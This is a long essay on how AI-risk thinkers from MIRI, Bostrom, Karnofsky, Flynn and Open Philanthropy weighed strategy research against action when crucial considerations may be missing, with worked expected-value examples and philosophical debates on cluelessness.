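For 2014 he planned to do more interviews, which took only a few hours of staff time each, and put more effort into explaining finished work. He also planned to describe strategic research projects that graduate students could take on. *Research survey*, a guide for people seeking grants to study the future impact of AI, later credited both his list of strategic projects and MIRI's technical agenda.

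The mathematics programme did bring in new people. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* of its Friendly AI research, 227 people sent serious applications to attend workshops between June and December 2013. MIRI considered 60 of them promising, and 23 attended that year. About half of those who attended were people MIRI had hardly known before. One newcomer was Nate Soares, who had learned the necessary mathematics from textbooks on MIRI's list of recommended courses.

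### Soares's answer in 2015

Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015. The following week, he took questions on the EA Forum in *I am Nate Soares AMA* and said he expected his new job to involve much more thinking about global coordination and much less about particular mathematical problems. This is one case of what Muehlhauser had predicted, that people would come for the mathematics and move on to strategy.

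Dai asked him how he dealt with the possibility that MIRI's work was irrelevant or even harmful, for instance because its published ideas might help somebody build an unfriendly AI. Dai didn't know how to tell whether MIRI's strategy had a positive expected impact.

Soares saw only two broad ways for humanity to succeed. Researchers could build a safe AI powerful enough to stop dangerous ones, or the world could coordinate well enough to proceed slowly or to reach whole brain emulation first. He thought both were hard and the first was slightly more promising. Without such efforts, he expected almost every path to end in unfriendly AI. If MIRI's research helped somebody build an unfriendly AI, it would therefore mostly hasten a disaster he already expected. He thought this risk was justified because the first way required the same research.

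His example was the theory of how to reason without time to work out all the logical consequences of what one knows. A good theory would probably bring powerful AI closer, but he preferred ten years that ended with well-understood systems to twenty years with nineteen spent on makeshift methods and one on trying to patch them.

A little algebra shows how much his argument depends on pessimism. Let *w* be the chance of a good outcome without the research. Suppose the research rescues a fraction *a* of the futures that would have gone badly and ruins a fraction *b* of those that would have gone well. It changes the chance of success by

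*a*(1 − *w*) − *bw*.

Suppose the research ruins a tenth of the good futures. If *w* is 5 percent, this lowers the chance of a good future by half a percentage point, and the research is worthwhile if it rescues a little over 0.5 percent of the bad futures. If *w* is 50 percent, it has to rescue more than 10 percent of the bad futures. Soares and someone more hopeful about the world's chances could therefore agree on the research's effects but disagree on whether MIRI should do it.

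Losing ten years would also make Soares's second way to succeed less likely. If the world had a 1 percent chance each year of learning to coordinate well enough, it would have about an 18 percent chance over twenty years and slightly under 10 percent over ten. Soares strongly supported efforts at coordination, but research that brought AI closer would leave less time for them.

### When a simple rule is enough

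Soares said that several rules of thumb also influenced him. One was that the best way to find out which problems are real is to start solving the ones that seem real. Another was that someone who sees a big fire should try to put it out, without spending too much time worrying about whether this might start worse fires elsewhere.

The first rule works well when an attempt is cheap, mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. For example, a company can learn from an early product when customers don't buy it. MIRI's workshops were cheap, and a failed proof is usually obvious, so the rule was a good guide to which mathematical problems were difficult or badly stated. It was a much worse guide to whether publishing the solutions would help the wrong people, because that harm might not appear for decades, and by then nobody could withdraw the ideas.

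The fire rule rests on experience. People have fought enough fires to know that firefighting seldom starts worse ones, and they know the exceptions, such as throwing water on burning oil. It would be foolish to reopen the question during an ordinary fire. Nobody has the same experience with superintelligence. Dai was in effect asking whether MIRI's work would reduce the danger or increase it, and following a rule not to worry too much means assuming that it would reduce it.

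Soares could reply that if disaster is coming anyway, a second disaster would destroy little more. That is a reasonable defence, but it relies on his earlier claim that almost every path leads to disaster. The rule gives someone who rejects that claim no separate reason to support the work.

The danger that Muehlhauser had acknowledged in 2013 remains even if every future would otherwise end in extinction. Suppose the research turns 1 percent of those futures into good outcomes and 2 percent into almost friendly ones. If an almost friendly outcome is half as much worse than extinction as a good outcome is better, the gain and the loss cancel out. The researchers therefore need some estimate of how likely their work is to produce outcomes worse than extinction.

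Still, Soares advised only against spending *too much* time on such worries. A limit is sensible because deliberation takes time and there may always be another consideration that nobody has thought of. MIRI had also spent years on strategy before it chose mathematics. But his advice doesn't define "too much", which should depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

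## Bostrom's advice for acting when considerations may be missing, 2014

Soares left open how much worry about hidden harm is too much. Bostrom had given his fullest answer a year earlier, in the second half of his July 2014 talk and in chapters 14 and 15 of his book *Superintelligence*, published the same month. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarised chapter 14 in *Superintelligence 27* and *Superintelligence 28* and chapter 15 in *Superintelligence 29*, all in March 2015, adding other people's objections and comments.

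### When to stop calculating

Bostrom compared the problem to chess. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end, because the number of possible games grows exponentially. It looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and scores each resulting position with a rough formula that counts the pieces and allows for mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Players value control of the centre only because they know from experience that it tends to go with winning. Economists do something similar when they judge a policy by its effects on national income, employment, equality and the environment.

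Bostrom first suggested that utilitarians use a rule of thumb he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule could fail if some possible futures were far worse than extinction, since it might then be worth accepting a slightly higher existential risk to avoid them. It is also hard to apply, because few people can tell whether a decision raises or lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. He therefore looked for more concrete aims, such as wisdom, international cooperation and developing technologies in a better order.

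The comparison with chess fails in one respect, which is that Bostrom had no past cases to learn from. Chess masters know which features of a position matter because they have finished thousands of games, and a program can adjust its formula in the same way. Nobody has watched a civilisation go through the invention of superintelligence, so Bostrom had to choose his features by argument, even though the conclusions of such arguments had kept reversing.

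### Signposts

Bostrom called these more concrete aims signposts. A signpost is a quantity that people can use to find their general direction. They need strong reasons to think that more of it is good, or that more of it is bad. It should also be "visible from afar", so that they can easily tell whether an action increases or decreases it.

The two requirements conflict. More expected value is certainly good, but aiming at it gives no help, because working out whether an action increases it is the original problem. The number of people in a lecture room is easy to count and fairly easy to change, but it is hard to say whether having more people there makes the world better. A useful signpost is a compromise between these extremes. At this stage, Bostrom set aside how much influence anyone has over a quantity and asked only whether people should want more of it if they could have it without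 giving anything up.

The following list combines material from Bostrom's talk, his slides and the book. He called the signs very tentative and expected people to disagree with them. The control problem, in the sixth row, is how to keep a superintelligence from acting against its makers' intentions.

| Quantity | Is more or faster better? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | No | AI arrives sooner, and people can build it with less understanding |
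| Whole brain emulation | Probably not | The research may lead to neuromorphic AI instead |
| Biological enhancement of human intelligence | Yes | Smarter people should be better at the control problem, which needs foresight |
| AI | No, slightly slower is better | There is more time to prepare |
| The leading AI project's margin over the second | Yes, ideally many years | The leader can slow down at the end to add safety measures |
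| Solutions to the control problem | Yes | They reduce the risk from superintelligence directly |
| International peace and cooperation | Yes | People are less likely to use powerful technology in a war |
| The effective altruism movement | Yes | It looks good in many ways |
| Synthetic biology | Probably not | It could create existential risks, though it may help with enhancement |
| Nanotechnology | No | It is safer after superintelligence than before |
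| Economic growth | Unclear | People who have thought hard about it disagree |
| Preventing small and medium catastrophes | Unclear | A lesser disaster may lead to better safeguards or to collapse |

Bostrom called the growth of effective altruism "robustly good" at an effective altruism conference, and the control problem was one of his institute's main subjects. That doesn't make him wrong, but people should probably look hardest for missing considerations when a conclusion suits them.

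### How firm the signs are

The entry on hardware rests on several considerations. According to *Superintelligence 27*, chapter 14 also covers the hardware overhang, the amount of computing power already available when someone works out how to build a superintelligence. A large overhang makes the intelligence explosion faster. That raises the chance of a singleton, a single body able to make the world's most important decisions, which could prevent later conflicts. But it also leaves less time to respond and gives small, careless projects a better chance. Better hardware also helped safety considerably by making possible the internet, where people concerned about AI risk found one another, though Bostrom thought computers were probably already good enough for that.

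Kenzi Amodei, whom Grace interviewed, doubted that last step. People in the 1800s could have said they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s could have said they had enough computing power. If progress has repeatedly brought benefits nobody predicted, it is hard to judge now that they have run out.

She also raised the Great Filter as a possible crucial consideration. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign that anyone has colonised space, so some step between the formation of a star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. This step is the Great Filter. If it lies in humanity's future, something usually destroys civilisations at about this stage. A superintelligence that spread across the universe would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced, so that kind of AI is probably not the filter. Other dangers would then deserve more weight, especially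 those that come before AI. This would undermine Bostrom's preference for slower hardware, which assumes that waiting is fairly safe compared with the transition to AI.

Readers quickly found gaps in this argument. An AI could kill everyone without leaving Earth, and the hard step may have come early, such as at the origin of cells. The Great Filter therefore does little to settle how fast computer chips should improve, though it shows that an argument from astronomy can be relevant to that question.

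The chapter complicates the earlier debate about emulation, because if emulations come first, humanity may later face a second transition, to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 30 percent risk of disaster. If emulations come first with a 10 percent risk, and AI follows with a 20 percent risk, the total is 28 percent, which is slightly better. If the second risk is 25 percent, the total is 32.5 percent, which is slightly worse. Bostrom thought that emulation probably made the first transition safer but that the combined effect was unclear.

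The case for a large lead comes from a model of a race in *Superintelligence 28*. Each team's chance of winning depends on its ability, minus a penalty for the precautions it takes, so close rivals are tempted to cut safety. Grace pointed out that a team gains nothing by winning if the world is ruined, so many versions of the model predict too little safety rather than none. Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy, questioned the penalty, since safety might help a team win if customers prefer careful companies or if useful systems have to work closely with people. He also thought "AI" was too coarse a category for this analysis because the field contains so many kinds of research.

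Bostrom made a similar point about other fields in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015). Bioengineering includes human enhancement, which he thought likely to reduce existential risk, and gene synthesis, which he thought likely to increase it. A donor who funds only the beneficial part may still do harm, because other funders may respond by moving their money to a neighbouring part. A whole field can therefore be an easily recognised signpost without being clearly good or bad, while a narrower signpost may be clearly good or bad but have its effect cancelled by other people's reactions.

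One of his examples suggests a way around this. If 100 talented people joined AI safety and another 100 joined AI development, he expected existential risk to fall substantially, even if faster AI was bad in itself, because the safety field was much smaller. To use invented numbers, if safety had 50 people and development had 10,000, safety research would triple while development grew by 1 percent. The example still assumes that safety research mostly helps safety, which Wei Dai doubted.

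### Waiting and studying

Bostrom ended the talk with six pieces of advice, which he described as things one might do "a little bit of". The first two were to avoid hasty action, particularly if it is irreversible, and to invest in analysis that might find the missing considerations.

Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is 6 − 4 = 2, so someone who has to decide now should act. Someone who can first learn which it is will act only in the good case, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The information is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4, and waiting for it is worthwhile if the delay loses less than that.

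Real analysis is less reliable. If a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, following it is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, only 2 more than acting at once. At 60 percent accuracy, following it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so strategy research has to be more accurate than that to justify any delay.

Whether an act can be reversed also matters. Suppose a person can try the act, notice quickly if it is going wrong, and stop after losing only 1. Trying it is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, almost as much as knowing the sign beforehand. Starting a small programme that can easily be shut down is often better than years of study. Publishing a dangerous idea cannot be undone, and one person can do it alone, so the most optimistic member of a group may decide for everyone. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

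### Discounting a new argument

The third piece of advice is to remember that changes in expected value are probably smaller than they look. Somebody who discovers a radical new argument will be inclined to change their plans radically, but if people keep discovering such arguments, another may soon undo this one. Bostrom's slides mention "quiescence search", a technique in which a chess program looks further ahead when a position is unsettled. A player who has just captured a queen may seem to be winning only because the opponent hasn't yet had a turn to recapture.

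Suppose a plan looks worth 100, but there is a 30 percent chance that an unseen consideration flips its value to −100. The plan is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. A plan that looks worth 50, with a 5 percent chance of flipping to −50, is worth 45 and is the better choice.

Suppose the unseen consideration turns up. Someone who takes every argument at face value moves from +100 to −100 and would give up as much as 100 to stop the plan. Someone who allows a 30 percent chance of another reversal moves from +40 to −40 and would give up only 40. Both now oppose the plan, but the second person is less likely to oppose it in ways that are hard to undo.

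If several more reversals are possible, each with an independent 30 percent chance, the value shrinks to 40 percent of its previous size with each one, from 100 to 40, then 16, then 6.4. The sign stays the same, but after a few steps the conclusion carries little weight. The same applies to the nanotechnology ladder, where anyone who expects many more steps has little reason to fight hard for the latest conclusion.

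However, very large estimates remain large after the discount. If a plan affects the whole future of humanity and looks worth a billion instead of 100, its value after discounting for three possible reversals is still 64 million. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, a speculative plan can outweigh every ordinary good even after a heavy discount.

### Other values and nearer aims

Bostrom's fourth suggestion was to allow for uncertainty about morality. He described an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability that it is true. The delegates discuss and bargain until they reach a compromise, and the person acts on it. If someone gives a 70 percent probability to a theory concerned mainly with the far future and 30 percent to one concerned with duties to family and friends, the first theory would win every vote under simple majority rule.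 In the parliament, its delegates might choose the person's career and, in return, let the other delegates insist that the person keep promises at home. Bostrom thought this method was unlikely to recommend anything completely crazy.

His fifth suggestion was to focus more on near-term and convenient aims. If someone is partly selfish and partly altruistic, and their altruistic reasoning keeps reversing, perhaps they should follow the selfish part until the altruistic part settles down. This advice has some merit, though it sounds like an excuse. When two options look about equally good for the distant future, it is reasonable to choose the one with a small, certain benefit today. The advice is less convincing when the long-run effects are large but unclear, because a duty still matters just as much when we are confused about it. Near-term aims can also be altruistic. In the 2015 conversation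 with Open Philanthropy, Bostrom listed better treatment of farm animals and less painful ways of slaughtering fish among the projects with large short-term benefits.

### Building capacity

Bostrom's last piece of advice was to improve civilisation's capacity to think wisely about such questions, instead of pursuing very specific goals. He meant a greater tendency to use powers well, not more powers. Chapter 15 is more definite and, in the summary in *Superintelligence 29*, treats a discovery as making a piece of information available earlier. Most results in mathematics and philosophy can wait, perhaps for cleverer people or machines, whereas results about AI safety may be useless if they come late. Bostrom quoted a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal shows that a mathematician was able to do something important and didn't.

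Among urgent projects, Bostrom preferred those that look good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and where extra effort can bring much more progress. He thought strategic analysis and capacity building both qualified. Capacity building included assembling a network of well-informed donors and shaping the young field of AI safety so that its members would respond to new crucial considerations. He also supported technical safety work and good practices among AI researchers.

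One member of the reading group thought a preference for robustly good projects looked like ambiguity aversion, the habit of avoiding a gamble merely because its odds are unclear. If project R yields 5 in every scenario, and project S yields 20 or −6 with equal probability, S is worth 7 on average, so it is the better choice. The commenter could see one defence of the preference, since people tend to overestimate the benefits of their own projects. If the 20 is really 14, S is worth only 4 and R is better. But the commenter didn't think Bostrom had made this case.

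Bostrom admitted that a crucial consideration could show that capacity building is a mistake too. One candidate is Dai's 2011 guess that slightly smarter people might be more dangerous than either ordinary people or geniuses. Another is that a rich and talented community that takes superintelligence seriously could decide to build it. Bostrom tried to rule out such problems by asking for better use of powers rather than more powers, but a support base consists largely of money, talent and influence, which are powers.

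### The sign of doing nothing

The advice to be slow assumes that waiting is fairly harmless. In the first illustration, doing nothing was worth 0. Suppose it is worth −3 because some other danger grows in the meantime. Someone who learns the sign first now gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, so the knowledge is worth 2.8 instead of 4. If doing nothing is worth −10, as bad as the act going wrong, the knowledge is worth nothing and the person should act without waiting for it. This is close to how Soares saw MIRI's position in 2015.

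Bostrom knew that we also can't tell whether ordinary behaviour does more good than harm. He imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The main effect might be slightly faster progress in AI, and so she may have made the world worse in expectation. Withholding the mailing list would also have consequences, so she can't avoid the problem by doing less.

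Analysis may also never end. Suppose each year of study subtracts 1 from the result in the first illustration and has some fixed chance of settling the sign. If the chance is 20 percent, the study takes five years on average, and the expected result is 6 − 5 = 1, which is worse than acting immediately. Study is worth starting only if the chance exceeds 25 percent. Nobody knows the chance for a question such as whether emulation should come first, but complaints at the Singularity Institute in 2012 that strategy work was going in circles suggest that it was low for the people working on it then.

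A reader of Bostrom's talk on the EA Forum proposed a way to estimate how much remains to be found. If new considerations change the plan less and less, the search is probably nearing its end, but if large corrections keep coming, more exploration is worthwhile. This is sensible, though a period without large corrections may only mean that everyone is thinking along the same lines. Another reader suggested that altruists don't need to predict everything if they are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time. They could then stick to projects they think are 90 percent likely to be good. But as the reader noticed, a person may be well calibrated about elections or sports and badly calibrated about superintelligence, where there are no results to check.

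### Many perspectives or one long chain

Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, published a more general argument on GiveWell's blog a month before Bostrom's talk. He contrasted two ways of making decisions. In what he called sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the world, usually as a chain of steps, and follows it to its conclusion. In cluster thinking, they draw a conclusion from each of several perspectives and limit the weight of any very uncertain perspective, however large the numbers it produces.

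A long chain of reasoning can fail at any step. If a conclusion needs seven steps and each is 80 percent likely to be right, the chance that all seven are right is only about 21 percent. Cluster thinking would weigh the argument alongside other evidence, such as what experienced people think, whether similar arguments have worked out before, and whether the plan breaks ordinary rules of good conduct. It also deals with the problem that discounting couldn't solve, because a huge number at the end of a doubtful argument can't override everything else.

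Karnofsky thought people should keep using long chains of reasoning to produce new ideas and open assumptions to criticism, but that cluster thinking was better for final decisions. Grace had a related worry about chapter 14, and warned readers of *Superintelligence 27* about brittle arguments.

The institute's history supports both sides. In 1997 a cluster thinker would hardly have tried to build a superintelligence because of Yudkowsky's proof about the meaning of life. But the same person might have paid little attention to the idea that such a machine could kill everyone, since almost nobody believed it. A crucial consideration is often one that most perspectives have missed, so counting perspectives is a poor way to discover it. Karnofsky's division of labour, which uses chains of reasoning to generate ideas and many perspectives to make decisions, seems a reasonable response.

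### Cluelessness

Philosophers had been discussing a more general version of the problem. If acts should be judged partly by their consequences, and most of those consequences cannot be predicted, people may have no idea which acts are best. James Lenman had used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make acts right or wrong. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves replied by distinguishing a simple form of the problem from a complex one.

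Simple cluelessness arises when somebody has no more reason to expect a distant effect from one act than from another. A person who drives to the shops may delay a stranger, who then conceives a different child, who may grow up to be a tyrant. But staying at home could just as easily lead to a tyrant. These possibilities cancel out, so the person can decide based on the effects they can foresee. Greaves concluded that simple cluelessness is no real threat.

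In the complex form, there are definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. She thought this problem was real and especially pressing for effective altruists. The growth debate fits this description because Yudkowsky and Christiano each had a systematic reason for his view, and these reasons don't cancel out the way random accidents do.

One way to express complex cluelessness is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the first illustration, suppose the evidence supports any probability of success between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected value is then anywhere from −2 to +4, so the person can no longer use it to decide whether to act. Not everyone accepts that a rational person can have such ranges, so Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketched an account of the problem without them. He still thought the standard tools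 of decision theory couldn't handle the problem. Lok Lam Yim challenged Greaves in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, arguing that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believed.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Greaves's complex cases involve reasons that people already know, whereas undiscovered crucial considerations are closer to the subject of a series of EA Forum posts by Anthony DiGiovanni. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) starts from the fact that people can't conceive of many of the futures their acts might lead to, which he calls unawareness. It is unclear how to calculate an ordinary expected value when many possible outcomes can't be listed.

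He instead uses an expected value that explicitly allows for the missing outcomes. But so little constrains the estimate that it has to be very imprecise, and he argues that the ranges for different strategies can't be ranked. He also rejects the reply that a strategy that seems good is at least better than chance, partly because people have so often found considerations that reverse whether a strategy looks good or bad. Bostrom took these past reversals as a reason for more analysis.

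The argument challenges Bostrom's third piece of advice. The discount in the second illustration used a 30 percent chance of a reversal. If the chance could be anything from 20 to 60 percent, the plan's value could be anything from +60 to −20, and the discount no longer shows whether the plan is worth pursuing. Calling capacity building robustly good doesn't help either, because unawareness applies to that judgement too.

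DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument in *Cluelessness* and asked for direct criticism, and the EA Forum published several replies as part of a competition. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* addresses his standard for preferring one act to another. On that standard, a person must have grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to take every consequence into account, would assign the act a higher expected value. The reply is that people can reach such a verdict indirectly. A patient who doesn't know most of what a drug does may still have good grounds to think that a fully informed doctor would recommend it.

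This shows that a complete list of consequences isn't always necessary. But the patient can rely on trials and the doctor's record, and no similar evidence exists for plans to improve the next billion years. The reply works only if there is some indirect evidence that applies to the far future, which is hard to find for the same reason that the original problem is hard.

Other critics asked how unaware people must be before they have to suspend judgement. People never know every consequence of crossing the road, yet they can reasonably prefer to look first. DiGiovanni accepts that the boundary is unclear but thinks that people trying to do good impartially, for everyone and for all time, are past it. Another objection is that impartiality may not require people to compare acts in his way.

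Even if DiGiovanni is right, he gives people no more reason to do nothing than to act. They would have to choose on other grounds, such as the needs of people alive now or duties to those around them. Bostrom's fifth piece of advice had already suggested something similar.

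## The case for strategy research before action, 2016 to 2026

While philosophers debated whether anyone could rank plans for the far future, people who worried about AI still had to choose careers, and donors had to choose grants. The advice to study the large questions before acting became practical guidance for both. Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* told readers of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that strategic analysis was probably worth more than advocacy for the time being, because advocates had few good proposals to promote. He still thought the work was urgent, since solutions could take years to implement and some questions are easier to settle before governments and companies have fixed their positions.

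### Flynn's bottleneck

Carrick Flynn went further in a September 2017 essay on the EA Forum, arguing that most people who wanted to work on AI policy, including very talented ones, could not yet contribute much directly because nobody had worked out which policies would help. Flynn had recruited staff for FHI for more than a year and managed its AI strategy programme, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

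Flynn thought the field was short of "disentanglement research". According to EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, he coined the term for work in an area so new that people have not settled its basic concepts, questions or methods. He considered Bostrom a model of a researcher who did this well. Part of the job was to find the large questions nobody had asked yet, so that no crucial consideration was neglected.

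Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave the example that advanced AI might arrive through steady improvement, as industrial technology did, or through a sudden jump. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler each pictured this differently and had found it hard to explain their views to one another. Without a good classification of scenarios, two people may argue about a policy while imagining different futures. A classification would let them say that the policy could help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

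Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue that openness, competition law, regulation, campaigns against autonomous weapons and publicity about AI risk might all be harmful, and that invasive surveillance, more concentrated industries and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Nobody held these views firmly, and Flynn found them very counter-intuitive, but he couldn't dismiss them. He concluded that rules of thumb that had worked well elsewhere were a poor guide to AI policy.

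Flynn therefore wanted most policy work to wait. It was unclear whether governments should tighten intellectual property law for machine learning, set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. Laws are hard to reverse soon after people have lobbied for them, and arms races are easier to start than to stop. Flynn considered only three recommendations robust: fund safety research, commit to the common good and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between governments on fairly neutral ground. Brundage pointed out that a big new project might create opportunities for leaks and make the issue more political. He suggested that governments might instead subsidise existing developers that accepted inspections, though he saw drawbacks in that too.

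Flynn had tried disentanglement research and thought he was bad at it. He couldn't explain how anyone did it, and the only reliable sign of talent he knew of was past success. He thought everyone else should build skills, look for positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, and be ready to move quickly once a direction became clear. He compared them to builders who can't put up the frame of a house until somebody finishes the foundation.

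This advice is not entirely neutral, since sending ambitious people into government because AI will be important already influences AI policy and draws officials' attention to the technology. Other people keep passing laws in the meantime. Flynn recognised that if the research went slowly and AI came soon, there might be very little time to use the results. Some of his reviewers questioned how central disentanglement was, since many well-defined questions might still be unanswered.

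The forum now labels the essay "No longer endorsed", without explanation. The label applies to the whole essay, so it could refer to the bottleneck, the career advice or only outdated details, such as job openings at FHI. Flynn's later career is at most weak evidence that he had changed his mind about the bottleneck. He was the founding assistant director of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) before he worked on national security, technology law and AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *Carrick Flynn*. He might have avoided the CSET job if he still thought that policy had to wait, but he had also advised people to seek this kind of experience.

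### Strategy between values and tactics

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson extended the argument to all existential risks in *A case for strategy research* (2019). They wrote it partly to explain why they were founding Convergence, an organisation that would do strategy research, so they had a stake in the conclusion. They began by distinguishing kinds of research that people often discuss together.

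| Kind of research | Its question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we value? | Whether to aim for lower existential risk or less suffering on farms |
| Strategy | How can we best achieve a high-level goal? | How to divide money and people among existential risks |
| Tactics | How should we carry out the plan? | How to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI |
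| Informing | What is the world like? | How large each risk is and when it may arise |
| Improvement | How can we do the other kinds better? | What part intuitions should play in ethics |

Values guide strategy, strategy guides tactics, and all three guide implementation, from lobbying to hiring researchers. People who skip strategy research still follow a strategy, but they haven't examined it. For example, they may assume they should persuade influential people of anything that seems important. In a new field, nobody has had much chance to test such an assumption.

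Rozendal and his co-authors called a field strategically uncertain when its members don't know which actions would help, do nothing or do harm. They thought strategy research was most valuable at this stage, provided that people already roughly agreed on their goal. They also thought it was safer than action. Approaching the wrong officials, or the right ones badly, could make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously, and this might be hard to undo. A strategic recommendation has to pass through several more people before anyone acts on it, which leaves time to find any mistakes.

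However, an error in strategy can also misdirect everyone who relies on it, whereas a clumsy meeting with an official spoils one relationship. The essay itself lists other dangers. Researchers may discover a new way to cause a catastrophe, confuse important people with poor work, or exaggerate the uncertainty so that careful groups hold back and careless ones take the lead. Arguing for strategy research carries this last risk too.

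The essay proposes that the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the concepts are vague and people are still unsure of their values. It speeds up as each result suggests new questions, then slows again when the remaining questions are too hard or need information nobody has. By then, work at the level below is usually more valuable, so it is time to move on. The essay therefore recommends working at the highest level where new information would still make the most difference, while keeping some people on tactics and implementation in case they learn something that changes the strategy.

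The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because progress is slow at both the beginning and the end of the curve. When staff at the Singularity Institute felt in 2012 that strategy work was repeating itself without progress, they could have been near either end.

A commenter called Max suspected that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but that people had nearly exhausted the ones they could reliably find by this kind of research. David Kristoffersson disagreed. He accepted that strategists needed some data and some work on tactics, but expected them to find more insights like those that had created the field. Max said that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so, though he warned that foundational work can take longer to pay off. They didn't agree on what would count as valuable, so it is hard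 to say who was right.

Siebe Rozendal conceded that observing a political system from the inside, or talking to the people in it, can teach a lot at little risk. He said he had meant to warn only against trying to change the system. He also contrasted existential risk groups with companies, which can tell from their profits whether a strategy is working.

Another commenter thought large donors were too cautious about strange ideas. He argued that a donor with $10 billion should regularly spend $1 million on projects most people consider crazy, because a donor who funds only proposals that everyone likes will prepare only for dangers that many people can understand. This is a good way to search for missing considerations if the failures are harmless, but a bad way to fund lobbying, where a failure can leave the world worse off.

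### What a grantmaker could pay for

Muehlhauser faced this distinction in his own work after moving from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made since 2015 at least partly to improve AI governance. The aim was to improve the outcome of transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

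Intermediate goals were hard to choose. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might bring growth and make politics more cooperative, or leave too little time to prepare. The second question is close to the one Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about in 2013, and a foundation now had to take a position on it or stay out.

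Muehlhauser used a calculation to show how uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm affects its value. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. A second grant of the same size has the same chance of success but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it produces only 20 units on average, at $50,000 each. The second grant still does more good than harm on average, but a foundation with other options may turn it down. If the chance of harm were 40 percent, the grant would be worth nothing on average.

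This matters a great deal to a foundation that practises what Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, in which a few great successes make up for many failures. That approach works much better when failures only waste money than when they do damage. With AI governance grants, Muehlhauser had more often been unsure whether the effect would be good or bad than with grants for technical alignment research, though he thought the technical grants carried some of this uncertainty too.

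Open Philanthropy responded by funding research, for example at GovAI, into which intermediate goals would help. It also paid for scholarships, training, and advice to governments. It funded some advocacy for goals it had come to think were good, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. Muehlhauser had no firm list of goals because his expectations were still changing. Even the work he most admired had probably improved the odds only slightly, and he was usually still somewhat unsure that the effect was good.

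Muehlhauser opened the post with a success from nuclear security. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, two American foundations funded a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and others presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who passed a law later that year to help secure and dismantle the Soviet arsenal. By 2013 the programme had deactivated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the story only to show how much governance can achieve, but it also shows how fast research can lead to action. The senators lacked a plan, but hardly anyone needed persuading that stray nuclear weapons were bad, whereas people in AI governance often didn't know which changes to push for.

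The bottleneck Flynn described was still there four years after his essay. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported that Open Philanthropy still could not spend money in the area as quickly as it wanted. One reason was a shortage of people who shared its concern for the distant future. Another was that nobody could tell which intermediate goals gave a high return, or even which did more good than harm.

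### Karnofsky's list of questions

Karnofsky, also at Open Philanthropy, agreed in 2022 that a shortage of answers was holding back money and talent. He estimated that fewer than twenty people had full-time jobs working on the questions he considered most important. But he wanted the most creative people to work on hard questions that others had already identified, rather than look for entirely new crucial considerations.

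His first question was how difficult AI alignment will be. If there were good arguments that it is very hard, donors could spend heavily on spreading them and on helping countries and companies to coordinate. If it is fairly easy, donors might do better to speed up whichever countries or companies seemed likely to use the technology wisely. The same grant to a laboratory could be good or bad depending on the answer. He also asked how much it matters which country or company develops transformative AI first, and whether it would be better for it to arrive five years sooner or later. He thought donors could spend billions on changing such outcomes, but they first needed to be reasonably sure which outcomes they wanted.

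Karnofsky gave three reasons for preferring this work to a search for the unknown. The first was that he knew of no revolutionary crucial consideration from the previous decade, even though the people who had found the early ones were still looking. Effective altruists often encounter one radical idea after another when they join the movement, so they expect this to continue. But the movement's main ideas date from its earliest days or before. *Astronomical Waste*, for instance, is older than GiveWell.

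His second reason was that AI would probably matter whatever else turned out to be true. If the greatest moral problem were the suffering of electrons, a wise civilisation with advanced AI would be better able to solve it. He compared humanity to someone whose life is in danger, who should escape first and reconsider their goals later. He also thought work on the known questions might uncover new considerations.

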